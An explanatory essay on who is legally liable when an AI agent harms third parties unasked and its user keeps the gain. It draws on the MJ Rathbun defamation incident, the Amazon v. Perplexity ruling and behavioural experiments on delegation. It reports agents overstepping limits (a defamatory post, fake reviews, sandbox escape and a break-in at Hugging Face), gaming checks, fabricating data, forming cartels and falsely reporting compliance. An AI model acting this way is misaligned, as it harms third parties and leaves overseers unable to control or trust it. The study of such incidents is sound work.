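# When an AI Agent Does Unrequested Harm and Its User Keeps the Benefit

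## The problem and the people involved

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes a series of actions in the world toward a goal someone has set. People use agents to write code, book travel and handle parts of a business, and they usually state the goal and leave the method to the software. Sometimes the method is harmful or unlawful, which raises the question of who is legally responsible. One hard case is the user who never asked for the harm but learns of it afterwards (or easily could have) and keeps the benefit.

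A well-documented incident from February 2026 has most of these elements. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Maintainers decide which proposed changes go into the code. As Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the project was dealing with a surge of poor machine-written submissions and had begun to require a human who could show that they understood any new code. An AI agent using the account name MJ Rathbun submitted a change, and Shambaugh closed the request as a matter of routine. The agent then searched through his past contributions and his personal information online, and published a blog post containing some false details that accused him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting "his little fiefdom".

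The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run AI agents on their own computers with very little supervision. Its operator came forward anonymously about a week later, and Shambaugh reproduced much of their account in a follow-up post, *The Operator Came Forward*. The operator had set the agent up to work by itself, looking for bugs in open-source research software and submitting fixes. They had also told it to schedule its own routine tasks and to blog often about its work, so that they could read the blog instead of its messages. OpenClaw keeps a plain-text file describing each agent's personality, and this agent's file included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". The file's one stated rule was not to be an asshole or leak private information, followed by "Everything else is fair game."

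The operator's day-to-day replies to the agent were five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on one of its submissions, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator says they neither ordered the attack on Shambaugh nor read it before it was posted. When the agent told them about the angry reaction, they replied only, "you should act more professional". They kept the agent running for six days after publication and never explained why. Shambaugh noted in an earlier follow-up that it continued submitting code to other projects during that time. The agent posted an apology, but the attack stayed online. The operator's apology, which The Decoder quotes in *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, was conditional: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

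Much of this rests on the word of an anonymous person with an obvious reason to play down their part. Shambaugh put 75% on the agent having acted without direction or approval, 20% on the operator having directed or approved the attack, and 5% on a human having written it while posing as an AI. The activity data favor the first explanation. The account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in, after researching and writing it faster than a person could. But no outsider has seen the messages between the operator and the agent. According to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026), the operator deleted the virtual machine the agent ran on, so any records kept only there are presumably gone.

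The operator gained very little. Shambaugh wrote that the maintainers would not have merged the code anyway, because they later concluded that the proposed speed-up was too fragile and too dependent on the particular machine. Someone launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency token within an hour or two of the story going viral, but Shambaugh thinks opportunistic outsiders are the more likely source. As for the six days, he guesses that the operator found the experiment too interesting to stop. About a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent. The incident is good evidence that a person will tolerate harm done by their agent, but poor evidence about people who profit from such harm.

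### Principals, developers and unrequested acts

An agent can carry out tasks that a chatbot can only explain, such as running a phishing campaign. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes the usual construction as a language model surrounded by software that lets it break a large task into smaller ones, store and retrieve information, and use external programs such as search engines and payment systems. Agents vary in how independently they act, but in the arrangement that Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) describes, "the user delegates the goal, and the agent chooses what actions to take."

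An agent's *principal* is the person or organization it acts for. This is usually the user, such as MJ Rathbun's operator. The *developer* is the company that builds the model or the agent product. Developers are important to the question of who should pay, but they may know little about a particular agent. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several providers, so only the operator could see everything the agent was doing.

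An *unrequested act* is something an agent does to advance the goal its principal set, without the principal having ordered it or known of it beforehand. The definition excludes cases where the user hints at the act and waits for it, where a hacker has taken over the agent, and where the agent malfunctions in a way that serves nobody's goal.

An agent given an open-ended goal can do harm that its user never requested. Kolt discusses a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user sets a target and a budget but doesn't specify what the agent may do to suppliers, customers or competitors. Kolt worries that a capable agent will reach the easily measured goal by sacrificing things that are hard to measure, which the user cared about but forgot to mention.

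The operator says they did not ask for the post attacking Shambaugh. But the case is not clear-cut, because they had asked the agent for blog posts and told it to answer comments without checking first. In most real cases, the principal will probably have given a similarly broad permission without ever considering the specific act.

### Before, during and after

Arguments about such cases tend to conflate three stages that should be considered separately: setting the goal, the agent's harmful act, and what the user does afterward.

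The complaint about how the operator set the goal is carelessness. The operator gave an agent a combative personality file, public accounts and almost no supervision, and an ugly public quarrel was a foreseeable result. The strength of this complaint depends partly on who wrote the combative lines, which is still unclear. OpenClaw agents can edit their own personality files, and the operator says they do not know when the lines about not standing down and free speech were added. Shambaugh thinks the truth lies somewhere between the operator writing the file and the agent rewriting it.

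The operator was doing nothing when the agent published the post. If they are responsible simply because the agent was theirs, their responsibility comes from a rule that treats the agent's act as their own, which lawyers call attribution. It does not depend on anything they did or thought that night.

The aftermath is different, because by then the operator knew that people were objecting and could have read the post, taken it down or switched the agent off. They had set up the blog to monitor the agent. The passages Shambaugh quotes do not show when the operator first read the attack. This matters because someone who has only heard of "negative feedback" may know much less than someone who has read 1,100 words about a named individual.

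A principal can act well at one of these moments and badly at another. One might write careful instructions but behave badly on discovering a very unlikely result, while another might set up an agent recklessly but shut it down within the hour. The law has separate doctrines for the later stage, including ratification (later assent that gives an unauthorized act the effect of an authorized one) and, in criminal cases, willful blindness (deliberately avoiding confirmation of what one strongly suspects).

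### The guesthouse

Since the Matplotlib incident involved hardly any money, an invented case is more useful for working through the law.

The owner of a guesthouse tells an AI agent to "increase bookings". The agent posts 40 false reviews of a rival guesthouse. The owner gains $12,000 and the rival loses $30,000. The posts are recorded in the agent's log, a stored record of what it did, when, and on what instruction, but the owner reads only the bookings chart. In week three the rival complains to the owner, who does not reply, open the log, stop the agent or offer the rival any money.

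The instruction is lawful and ordinary. Nothing suggests that the owner meant any harm at the start or chose this agent because it would misbehave. For the first three weeks they do not know about the reviews, although they could have found out by looking at the log. After the complaint, they can no longer claim that nobody raised the matter. They might still doubt the complaint, because competitors sometimes make false accusations, but they can check it on their own computer.

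The owner gained less than the rival lost because only some of the guests the reviews drove away will have booked with the owner. Others will have gone to a third guesthouse or stayed at home. It therefore matters a great deal whether a court looks at the owner's gain or the rival's loss. If the owner handed over the whole $12,000, the rival would still be $18,000 short.

### Why the rival cannot sue the agent

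The agent wrote the reviews, but only a legal person, meaning a human being or an organization such as a company, can be sued. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, AI agents are not legal persons in any jurisdiction.

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a 2006 summary of the law by the American Law Institute, is the standard reference on agency law in the United States. It defines agency as a relationship between two persons in which one agrees to act on the other's behalf and under the other's control. Software cannot agree in the required sense, and an official comment in the *Restatement* classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them." An AI agent is therefore not an "agent" as lawyers have traditionally used the word.

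A federal appeals court took a similar view in August 2026. Amazon had sued the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. The claim relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking statute, which applies to "whoever" gains access to a computer without authorization. As McCarthy reports in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the court held that the assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Someone else must therefore have accessed Amazon's computers, and on the facts before it the court decided that the user had, not Perplexity. The digital-rights group EFF, which had filed a brief urging that result, welcomed the decision.

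The ruling is of limited help to the guesthouse. The judges confined it to the meaning of "access" in that statute and said they were not deciding about tort claims, the civil claims for harm that the rival would bring. They also said there was "little to no existing caselaw" on how to ascribe responsibility for AI agents. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and added comments to McCarthy's post, noted that if the software company did not take the legally significant action, the person using the software may be exposed to liability instead.

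Some scholars want agency law to apply more directly to AI agents. Matthew Scherer has argued that under agency law, agents are already expected to use discretion and sometimes to depart from what the principal wanted. Kolt points out that the *Restatement* qualifies its position with the words "at present" and cites only one article in support. Even if agency law did apply more directly, the rival would still need someone who can pay, because the guesthouse agent has no bank account of its own.

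Punishing the agent would not help either. Kolt doubts that fines or social disapproval could work on an AI agent. A company is also an artificial person, but fining it costs its shareholders money, and they can replace the managers. With an agent, only the principal and the developer are in that position. Deleting the agent also achieves little as a penalty because, as Shambaugh observes, anyone can copy or edit such software without limit.

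MJ Rathbun's account posted a comment claiming that an operator bears less responsibility than a human boss because the operator can correct the agent only by adding another line to its instructions. Shambaugh thought the comment was confused. It is also factually wrong, because the operator could switch the agent off at any time and eventually did.

So a person or a company has to be responsible, and calling the agent a tool does not settle how much of the responsibility is the guesthouse owner's. People who use ordinary tools generally choose what to do with them. The owner did not choose any of the 40 reviews, though they did choose what to do in week three.

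Does the owner become more responsible by staying silent and keeping the gain? If the owner is already fully responsible for the reviews from the day the agent posted them, the silence may add nothing to the rival's claim except perhaps a case for a harsher penalty. But if the owner is not responsible for them, because the owner neither wanted them nor knew about them when they were posted, the rival's whole case could rest on what happened after the complaint.

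## What agents do unasked, and how people behave when it pays them

The guesthouse owner might protest that nobody expects booking software to write fake reviews. How believable that is depends on how often agents do such things, which researchers have started to measure. They usually give an agent a goal it cannot fully reach honestly, along with enough access to cheat, and see what it does.

### Breaking rules to hit a target

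Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, built 40 scenarios of this kind, nearly half of them in healthcare. The agent works on a simulated computer where it can edit files and run programs. Its instructions include the rules it must follow and the metric used to measure its success. In one scenario, the agent recruits patients for a clinical trial and needs 50 eligible people a day. The database holds 55 patients, but 25 are ineligible because their lab result of 10.5 is above the cut-off of 10.0. An agent running on the model MiniMax-M2.7 decided that these 25 results were probably data entry errors, although nothing in the records suggested this, and replaced them all with invented values that met the cut-off.

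Each scenario has two wordings. In one, the user demands the result ("We must ensure that..."), while in the other the user only makes clear that a good result would be welcome. The softer wording is the better test of unrequested acts, because a user who demands 50 eligible patients from a pool of 30 has arguably hinted at the fraud. Four AI models scored every run, and the table gives the percentage of runs they judged to be intentional violations.

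| Model | Result encouraged | Result demanded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.8 | 16.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 22.5 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0 | 17.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.5 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 27.5 | 30.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 27.5 | 45.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 30.0 | 37.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 30.8 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.5 | 45.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.0 | 42.5 |
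| Grok 4.20 | 56.4 | 69.2 |

Each figure comes from 40 runs or slightly fewer, so a gap of a few points between two models means little. But the first column shows that most of these models would cheat even when nobody demanded the result. Claude Opus 4.7 is the exception, though with only 40 scenarios its true failure rate could be as high as about 9%.

When Li and colleagues asked the same models to judge their own runs afterwards, the models marked between 61% and 96% of their violations as unethical, so ignorance of the rules explains little of this behavior. The behavior was also hard to predict from the task. Agents preparing a journal submission manipulated the data in 66.7% of runs, while agents doing nearly the same work for a grant renewal did so in 4.5%. Upgrading to a newer model did not reliably reduce the behavior. The rate fell in five product families and rose in four, including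 from 6.3% to 21.2% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5.

Developers have since replaced most of these models, and the newest ones seem to do better. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and its cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports more results from the test, including 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 14.1% for the older Claude Opus 5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide. For Opus 5.5, the plausible range is 1.2% to 7.8%.

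Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers tampering with the scoring system, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. Much of this cheating hurts only the user, who gets bad work. In one example, though, an agent told to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. The cheating rates of 0.8% and 62.8% therefore don't measure how often these agents harm third parties. That rate could be much lower, and nobody seems to have measured it across models.

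### What the user's own words change

A user might try to prevent this by telling the agent what not to do. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested how much that helps. They wrote 97 workplace scenarios in which an agent can complete its task only by breaking a rule, such as by releasing a payment that still lacks a signature. In one version the user states the rule in the instruction, and in another it appears only in an internal document that the task points to. They tested 12 models whose weights are public, so their results do not cover the leading commercial models.

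The agents broke the rule in 32.2% of runs when it was in a document and in 4.7% when the user had stated it. Lee and colleagues then added pressure to finish. They told the agent to "See this through to completion", and an automated message sent it back to work whenever it stopped early. The rates rose to 43.6% and 8.5%. Half of the additional violations came before any automated message had arrived, so the instructions to finish were enough to increase violations on their own. Plenty of users would casually write something like "See this through to completion", which is milder than the "Don't stand down" in MJ Rathbun's personality file.

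The models differed widely. When the rule was in a document and the agent was under pressure, GLM 5.3 broke it in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%. The agents had nearly always seen the rule before they broke it. Lee and colleagues had another model examine a sample of cases. In 89% of the document cases in that sample, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it, and the most common reason it gave for going ahead was the user's goal.

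Explicit prohibitions have limits too. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models a set of hacking exercises with three prompts. The strictest prompt listed the forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating dropped from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed exercises by cheating under the strictest prompt, and four models cheated more when given a warning.

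Both results suggest that users can prevent most violations of a rule by stating it in a sentence or two. This helps less when an agent does something its user never imagined, since nobody can list every bad way to increase bookings.

### When the misconduct makes money

Most of these tests reward the agent with a score. Vending-Bench, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs, is closer to a real business because the reward is money. An agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, sometimes competing with other agents at the same location. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into an average of just over $8,000 across five runs, and that it formed a cartel to fix prices when it had competitors. Price fixing between real competitors is a crime under US antitrust law.

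Later models had a mixed record. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had all done things such as forming cartels, lying about having paid refunds and using control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 only fixed prices, and did so less often. Its successor, Fable 5, returned to the earlier kinds of misconduct. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes it planning to lock a competitor "into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain" and inventing a cheaper quote to pressure a supplier. It was the only model to start price collusion when it played against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

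Claude Opus 5 then set the record in July 2026, with a mean final balance of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it fabricated bids from suppliers and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. According to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026), it also broke 11 agreements with rival agents, though GPT-5.6 Sol was the first to deal dishonestly, persuading rivals to accept a minimum price and immediately undercutting them.

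How far this behaviour was unrequested is debatable. BusinessDay reports that the instruction to Opus 4.6 was to "do whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance after one year". A court might well read "whatever it takes" as permission for sharp practice, but probably not for forming a cartel. In the Opus 5 test, the instruction was simply to make more money than the other models.

Opus 5 broke the most agreements and made the most money, while the better-behaved Opus 4.8 made less than its predecessor. A handful of models is too few to establish that misconduct caused the profit, and Andon Labs noticed that Opus 4.8 at its highest setting also used far more of its working memory for reasoning. Still, an owner who chose an agent only by its balance would have picked Opus 5, and might never have learned how it made the money.

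### Whether the agent reports what it did

Users may not learn from the final report that an agent broke a rule. Lee and colleagues checked the reports from 178 runs in which an agent broke a rule under pressure to finish. In 60 of them, about a third, the agent falsely stated that it had complied. In another 49 it described the action without calling it a violation, and in 2 it left the action out. The agent disclosed the violation in only 67 reports, and in 43 of those it also gave a justification.

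The 49 reports in the middle matter most when a user later claims not to have known. In one run, an agent released an unsigned research grant payment by using a procedure meant for payments that a bank had returned. It reported that it had "proceeded with the on-account disbursement method as per the documentation". Someone who knew the procedures could have spotted the problem in that sentence, but most people would have missed it.

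Lee and colleagues drew this sample only from tasks where the agent behaved well without the pressure, so the proportions may not hold for violations in general. The models that broke rules most often also tended to disclose their violations least. For instance, Gemma 4 26B falsely reported compliance in 12 of its 20 violations, while Qwen3.8 27B did so in none of its 10.

Asking models directly does not reliably get a true answer either. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all its capability evaluations. It examined five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking exercises. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that most of the five would not admit to cheating when asked.

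Figures from ordinary use are much lower. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used an AI judge to review 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In a public collection, 1.9% of sessions contained a severe case of the agent weakening the checks on its work without permission, and 1.8% contained a severe case of it overstating its success. In sessions from Zhang's organization, Transluce, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. The two groups used agents for different work, so the lower rates don't show that Transluce's people supervised their agents better. A judge that reads transcripts could also miss well-hidden cases.

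Concealment is common among the worst cases on record. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the evaluation group METR, lists cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. Of its 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. The catalogue includes only cases that somebody noticed and thought worth reporting, so they don't show how often such incidents happen. If a user asks the agent about its conduct, a reassuring answer is only weak evidence that all is well.

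### Break-ins during tests, and what the companies did next

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its own models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but without being asked, they got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, to learn how to beat the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had been communicating through an unsanctioned message board and that 700 of them joined the attack.

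OpenAI had some warning. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access. On July 5, after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service, the company opened a security incident. It repaired the service, incidentally wiping the message board, and restarted the tests. The leaders handling that incident did not know the message board existed. The break-in at Hugging Face followed within a week.

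Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and published a disclosure on July 16. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's alarm went off on July 19. The next day its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face, and on July 21 OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public.

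From then on OpenAI did much of what one would want from a principal. OpenAI (2026) said in its July disclosure and later updates that it had deactivated and encrypted the main model responsible, cut off researchers' access to it, reported the flaws to the software's maker and begun notifying the owners of other accounts the agents had used. It also delayed some training runs and let outsiders investigate. METR took no payment for its review, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. But METR's review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes, so the account of the company's response comes largely from OpenAI.

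Counting from July 19, OpenAI took two days to come forward, which compares well with the six days that MJ Rathbun's operator left the agent running. The company looks much worse if the count starts in late May. OpenAI partly concedes this in its technical report, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes as saying that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) also describes OpenAI agents taking over an old German-language wiki as another message board, and says that OpenAI seems to have known about it for many months without disclosing it.

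Hardly anyone could accuse OpenAI of keeping a benefit from the attack. OpenAI says it did not improve the agents' test scores, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent. California still sued in November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The complaint is about how OpenAI set up the tests, so it would stand even if the company had behaved perfectly afterwards.

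Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four similar cases, in which Claude models had entered real outside systems during security tests. According to its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic still judged the behavior misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in any of the cases.

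Agents did use concealment in the UK institute's own tests. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents running on both companies' models took unauthorized actions online. Moody adds that agents invented human identities to deceive people.

A principal's reaction can also influence what its agents do next. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents that shared a record of their work. A third of the agents cheated when the record was empty, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. When given a new problem and a clean record, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen only an empty record.

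So a business that quietly keeps the proceeds of an agent's cheating, and leaves the successful work where its other agents can read it, may lead those agents to cheat too. Marking the cheat as rejected did little to prevent this, since most of Vaid's agents copied it anyway. Those agents were cheating on automated checks, and it is unknown whether fake reviews would spread the same way.

### Asking a machine to cheat

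Unlike the companies in these incidents, which had little to gain from silence and drew a lot of public attention, ordinary users often have money at stake and nobody watching. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) provides the best evidence on how they behave, reporting 13 studies with over 8,000 participants.

Most of the studies used a die-roll task, a standard way to measure dishonesty. Participants see a die roll and report the result, and higher reports earn more money. When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. Other participants had a machine report for them, and the researchers gave each group a different way to instruct it. One group wrote rules stating what the machine should report for each number. Another picked the machine's training examples, which could come from honest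 or dishonest reporters. A third set a dial somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit.

Honesty fell as the instructions became vaguer. About three-quarters of people stayed honest when they had to write the rules, around half when they chose the training examples, and between 12% and 16% when they set a dial that could be turned toward profit. The pattern held whether people had to delegate or could choose to. This is probably because writing "if the die shows 1, report 6" feels like lying, while people who turn a dial toward profit can collect the same money without spelling out the lie.

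This fits the worry about open-ended goals, but the experiment is an imperfect match for real agents. A machine that only reports die rolls can raise profits only by misreporting them, so everyone who turned the dial had good reason to know they were asking for cheating. But an agent told to "increase bookings" could do so honestly in many ways. The dial result is therefore better evidence about people who want the cheating and prefer not to say so than about people who never thought of it. The sums were also small, and the cheating took money only from a research budget.

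Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language, either for another person or for an AI model. People did not consistently ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to, but the models carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than the human agents did. Explicit prohibitions reduced this but usually did not end it. The models were of the GPT-4 generation, so those compliance rates are out of date, but there is no similar reason to think that the people have changed.

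### Not looking, and sharing the blame

People also avoid learning things that would make a profitable choice uncomfortable. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007), participants chose between $6 and $5 for themselves. In the basic version, taking $6 left another person with $1, and taking $5 gave that person $5 too. About three-quarters chose the equal split.

The researchers then hid the other person's payoffs. The $6 option was equally likely to hurt the other person or to be better for both, and the participant could find out which by clicking a button, at no cost. Somewhat under half did not click. When the two people's interests did conflict, fewer than four in ten now chose the fair split. Many people who would have been generous if shown the other person's payoffs took the extra dollar when they could avoid seeing them.

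The original groups were small, but the finding has held up. In *Ignorance by choice*, Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023) combined later experiments of this type, with a total of 6,531 participants. They found that 40% avoided information that was easy to get, and that generous behavior was 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when everyone received it. Some of the 40% may have been lazy or incurious, but Vu and colleagues conclude that the evidence is consistent with people wanting an excuse that protects their self-image.

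Leaving a log unread is a lot like leaving the button unclicked, but the participants knew there was an even chance of harm and exactly what they would learn by clicking it. A user with a thousand lines of routine entries doesn't know there is anything to find. The two cases are much more alike once a victim has complained.

Delegation is another way to feel better about a selfish result. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-interest through delegation*, had participants divide money with a passive recipient. Some divided it themselves, while others hired another participant to do it. Recipients got significantly less when hired agents decided. The participants who hired agents didn't have to tell them to share less, because they could keep hiring whichever agents shared the least, and the agents competed for the work. Users who switch to whichever AI agent brings in the most money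 could produce the same outcome without intending it.

In *Shifting the blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) studied whom victims punish for an unfair choice that someone else delegated. One participant could choose a fair or an unfair division among four people, or hand the choice to a second participant who would gain just as much from the unfair one. Those who lost out could then pay to punish the others. When the second participant chose the unfair division, the punishment fell mainly on that person, and the one who had delegated the choice largely escaped it. Participants seem to have anticipated this, because the prospect of punishment was a strong motive to delegate.

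That result may not carry over to software. The delegate in the experiment was a person with money to lose. An AI agent has none, so an angry victim may instead blame the user or the developer, or accept that "the AI did it" and give up.

### The experiment that is missing

All of this evidence concerns what people request, whom they choose to act for them, or what they avoid finding out before they decide. The guesthouse owner stays silent in week three, after the harm is done and the money is in the account. No published experiment appears to have tested whether people object, give back the money or keep quiet when they learn that their agent cheated unasked.

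Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, asked participants to approve or reject other people's estimates of the money in a jar, and paid them more for approving high ones. Participants approved inflated estimates more readily when the inflation had grown gradually than when it appeared all at once. Like a user who keeps the benefit of an agent's unrequested harm, they were approving something already done, but the estimators were not working toward a goal the participants had set.

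In the other study, *Do customers return excessive change in a restaurant?* (2013), Azar, Yosef and Bar-Eli had a restaurant give cash customers too much change. About two-thirds kept it. Customers who received the larger overpayment were more likely to return it, which suggests that people feel guiltier about keeping a lot of undeserved money than a little. But a waiter's mistake isn't wrongdoing, and some of the customers may not have counted their change.

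Many people might keep the guesthouse's $12,000, since keeping it requires no lie and no instruction. But it's also possible that few would, because a complaint from a named victim may be much harder to ignore than an unclicked button. The experiment would be cheap to run, because the die-roll task would need only a machine that sometimes inflates its reports without instructions, a message to the participant describing what it had done, and a button for returning the money.

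## When the agent's act already counts as the user's

Ratification is a principal's later assent to an unauthorized act. It matters only when the act doesn't already count as the principal's. Someone who posts a false review and is later pleased with it is no more liable than before, because the review was already their own act. The guesthouse owner may likewise have been responsible for the agent's 40 reviews from the day they appeared.

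Two theories could make the owner pay for reviews they knew nothing about. On the tool view, an AI agent is a piece of equipment, and whatever it does counts as the act of the person using it. On the agent view, it is more like an employee, and its user is vicariously liable for its wrongs, meaning liable because of their relationship to it. Each theory leaves some cases uncovered, and ratification becomes important when the rival's claim is one of them.

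### Software as equipment

The *Restatement* takes the tool view in section 1.04, comment e, which classes computer programs as instrumentalities of their users. Under the same comment, if a program malfunctions, even in a way nobody anticipated, its user is in the same legal position as the user of any other faulty equipment. "Malfunction" doesn't quite describe an agent pursuing the right goal by means its user would have forbidden, but there was little reason to address that case in 2006.

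Contract law has gone further. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a 1999 model law that every US state except New York has adopted. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start or answer transactions without a person reviewing each one. Under section 14, such programs can form a binding contract even if no one knew what they were doing or read the terms. If the guesthouse's agent orders 200 towels, the owner will normally have to pay for them. According to the official comment, the intention a contract needs comes from programming and using the machine. In another comment, the drafters anticipated programs that act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left the courts to adapt the definition to them.

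The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 is more limited. It bars courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Other law determines whether the action is attributable.

These statutes are of limited help to the rival. A person who sets up software to make deals has shown that they want to make deals, and the other side relies on that. But the rival never dealt with the owner's agent and is complaining of a tort, which neither statute covers.

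### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

The most important recent decision on the tool view is *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.*, a hacking-law ruling on Perplexity's shopping assistant. Judge Milan Smith (2026) set out the facts for a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's computer. When a user tells its assistant to find something on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

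Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the assistant's launch that Perplexity's AI products could not enter its store, and it repeated this afterwards. Perplexity decided not to send a signal that would have identified the assistant as an AI agent and let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California statute. In March 2026 the trial judge granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order barring the assistant from the site until the case was decided. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge thought Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorized Perplexity's access, whatever Amazon's customers had allowed.

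On appeal, Perplexity compared the assistant to a browser that fills in a shopper's address at checkout, and argued that software "has no 'intent' apart from what the user directs it to do". Amazon replied that the assistant chose its own steps, and that those choices were Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers issued the instructions. At the June hearing, according to a report carried by Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung said that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy" and suggested another one, in which the user hands Perplexity a key and Perplexity goes in.

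The panel lifted the injunction on August 4, 2026. Smith had ruled out the assistant as a mere tool, so the entry was either Perplexity's or the user's. The panel attributed it to the user because receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not amount to entry by Perplexity.

Earlier cases were of limited help to the judges. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, the same court held a company liable for causing messages to go out on Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, but the court assumed there was access without discussing it. In a later case, a trial judge found no access by a browser extension that passively collected data Facebook had already sent to its users, but Perplexity's assistant did more than that. Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favor, and worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary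 users guilty of helping Perplexity break in.

The ruling is narrower than the phrase "a tool, not a person" makes it sound. The panel left tort claims aside and did not decide whether a developer might, on different facts, control an agent so closely that the developer itself gains access. Smith added that the legal understanding of AI agents would "doubtless change" as they grow more sophisticated, and that the opinion applied only to the technology described in the parties' filings. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the panel was reviewing a temporary order, so it decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far.

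Where the software runs may matter a great deal. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the result could be different for an agent that contacts other companies' servers directly rather than through the user's device. The owner of a guesthouse might not know which kind they had bought. Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, compares the ruling with a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster beat a company that supplied ticket brokers with software and, as Goldman understands it, helped to relay their requests. He suggests that a provider that does enough of this may cross "some undefined and currently invisible line" and legally count as the one who acted.

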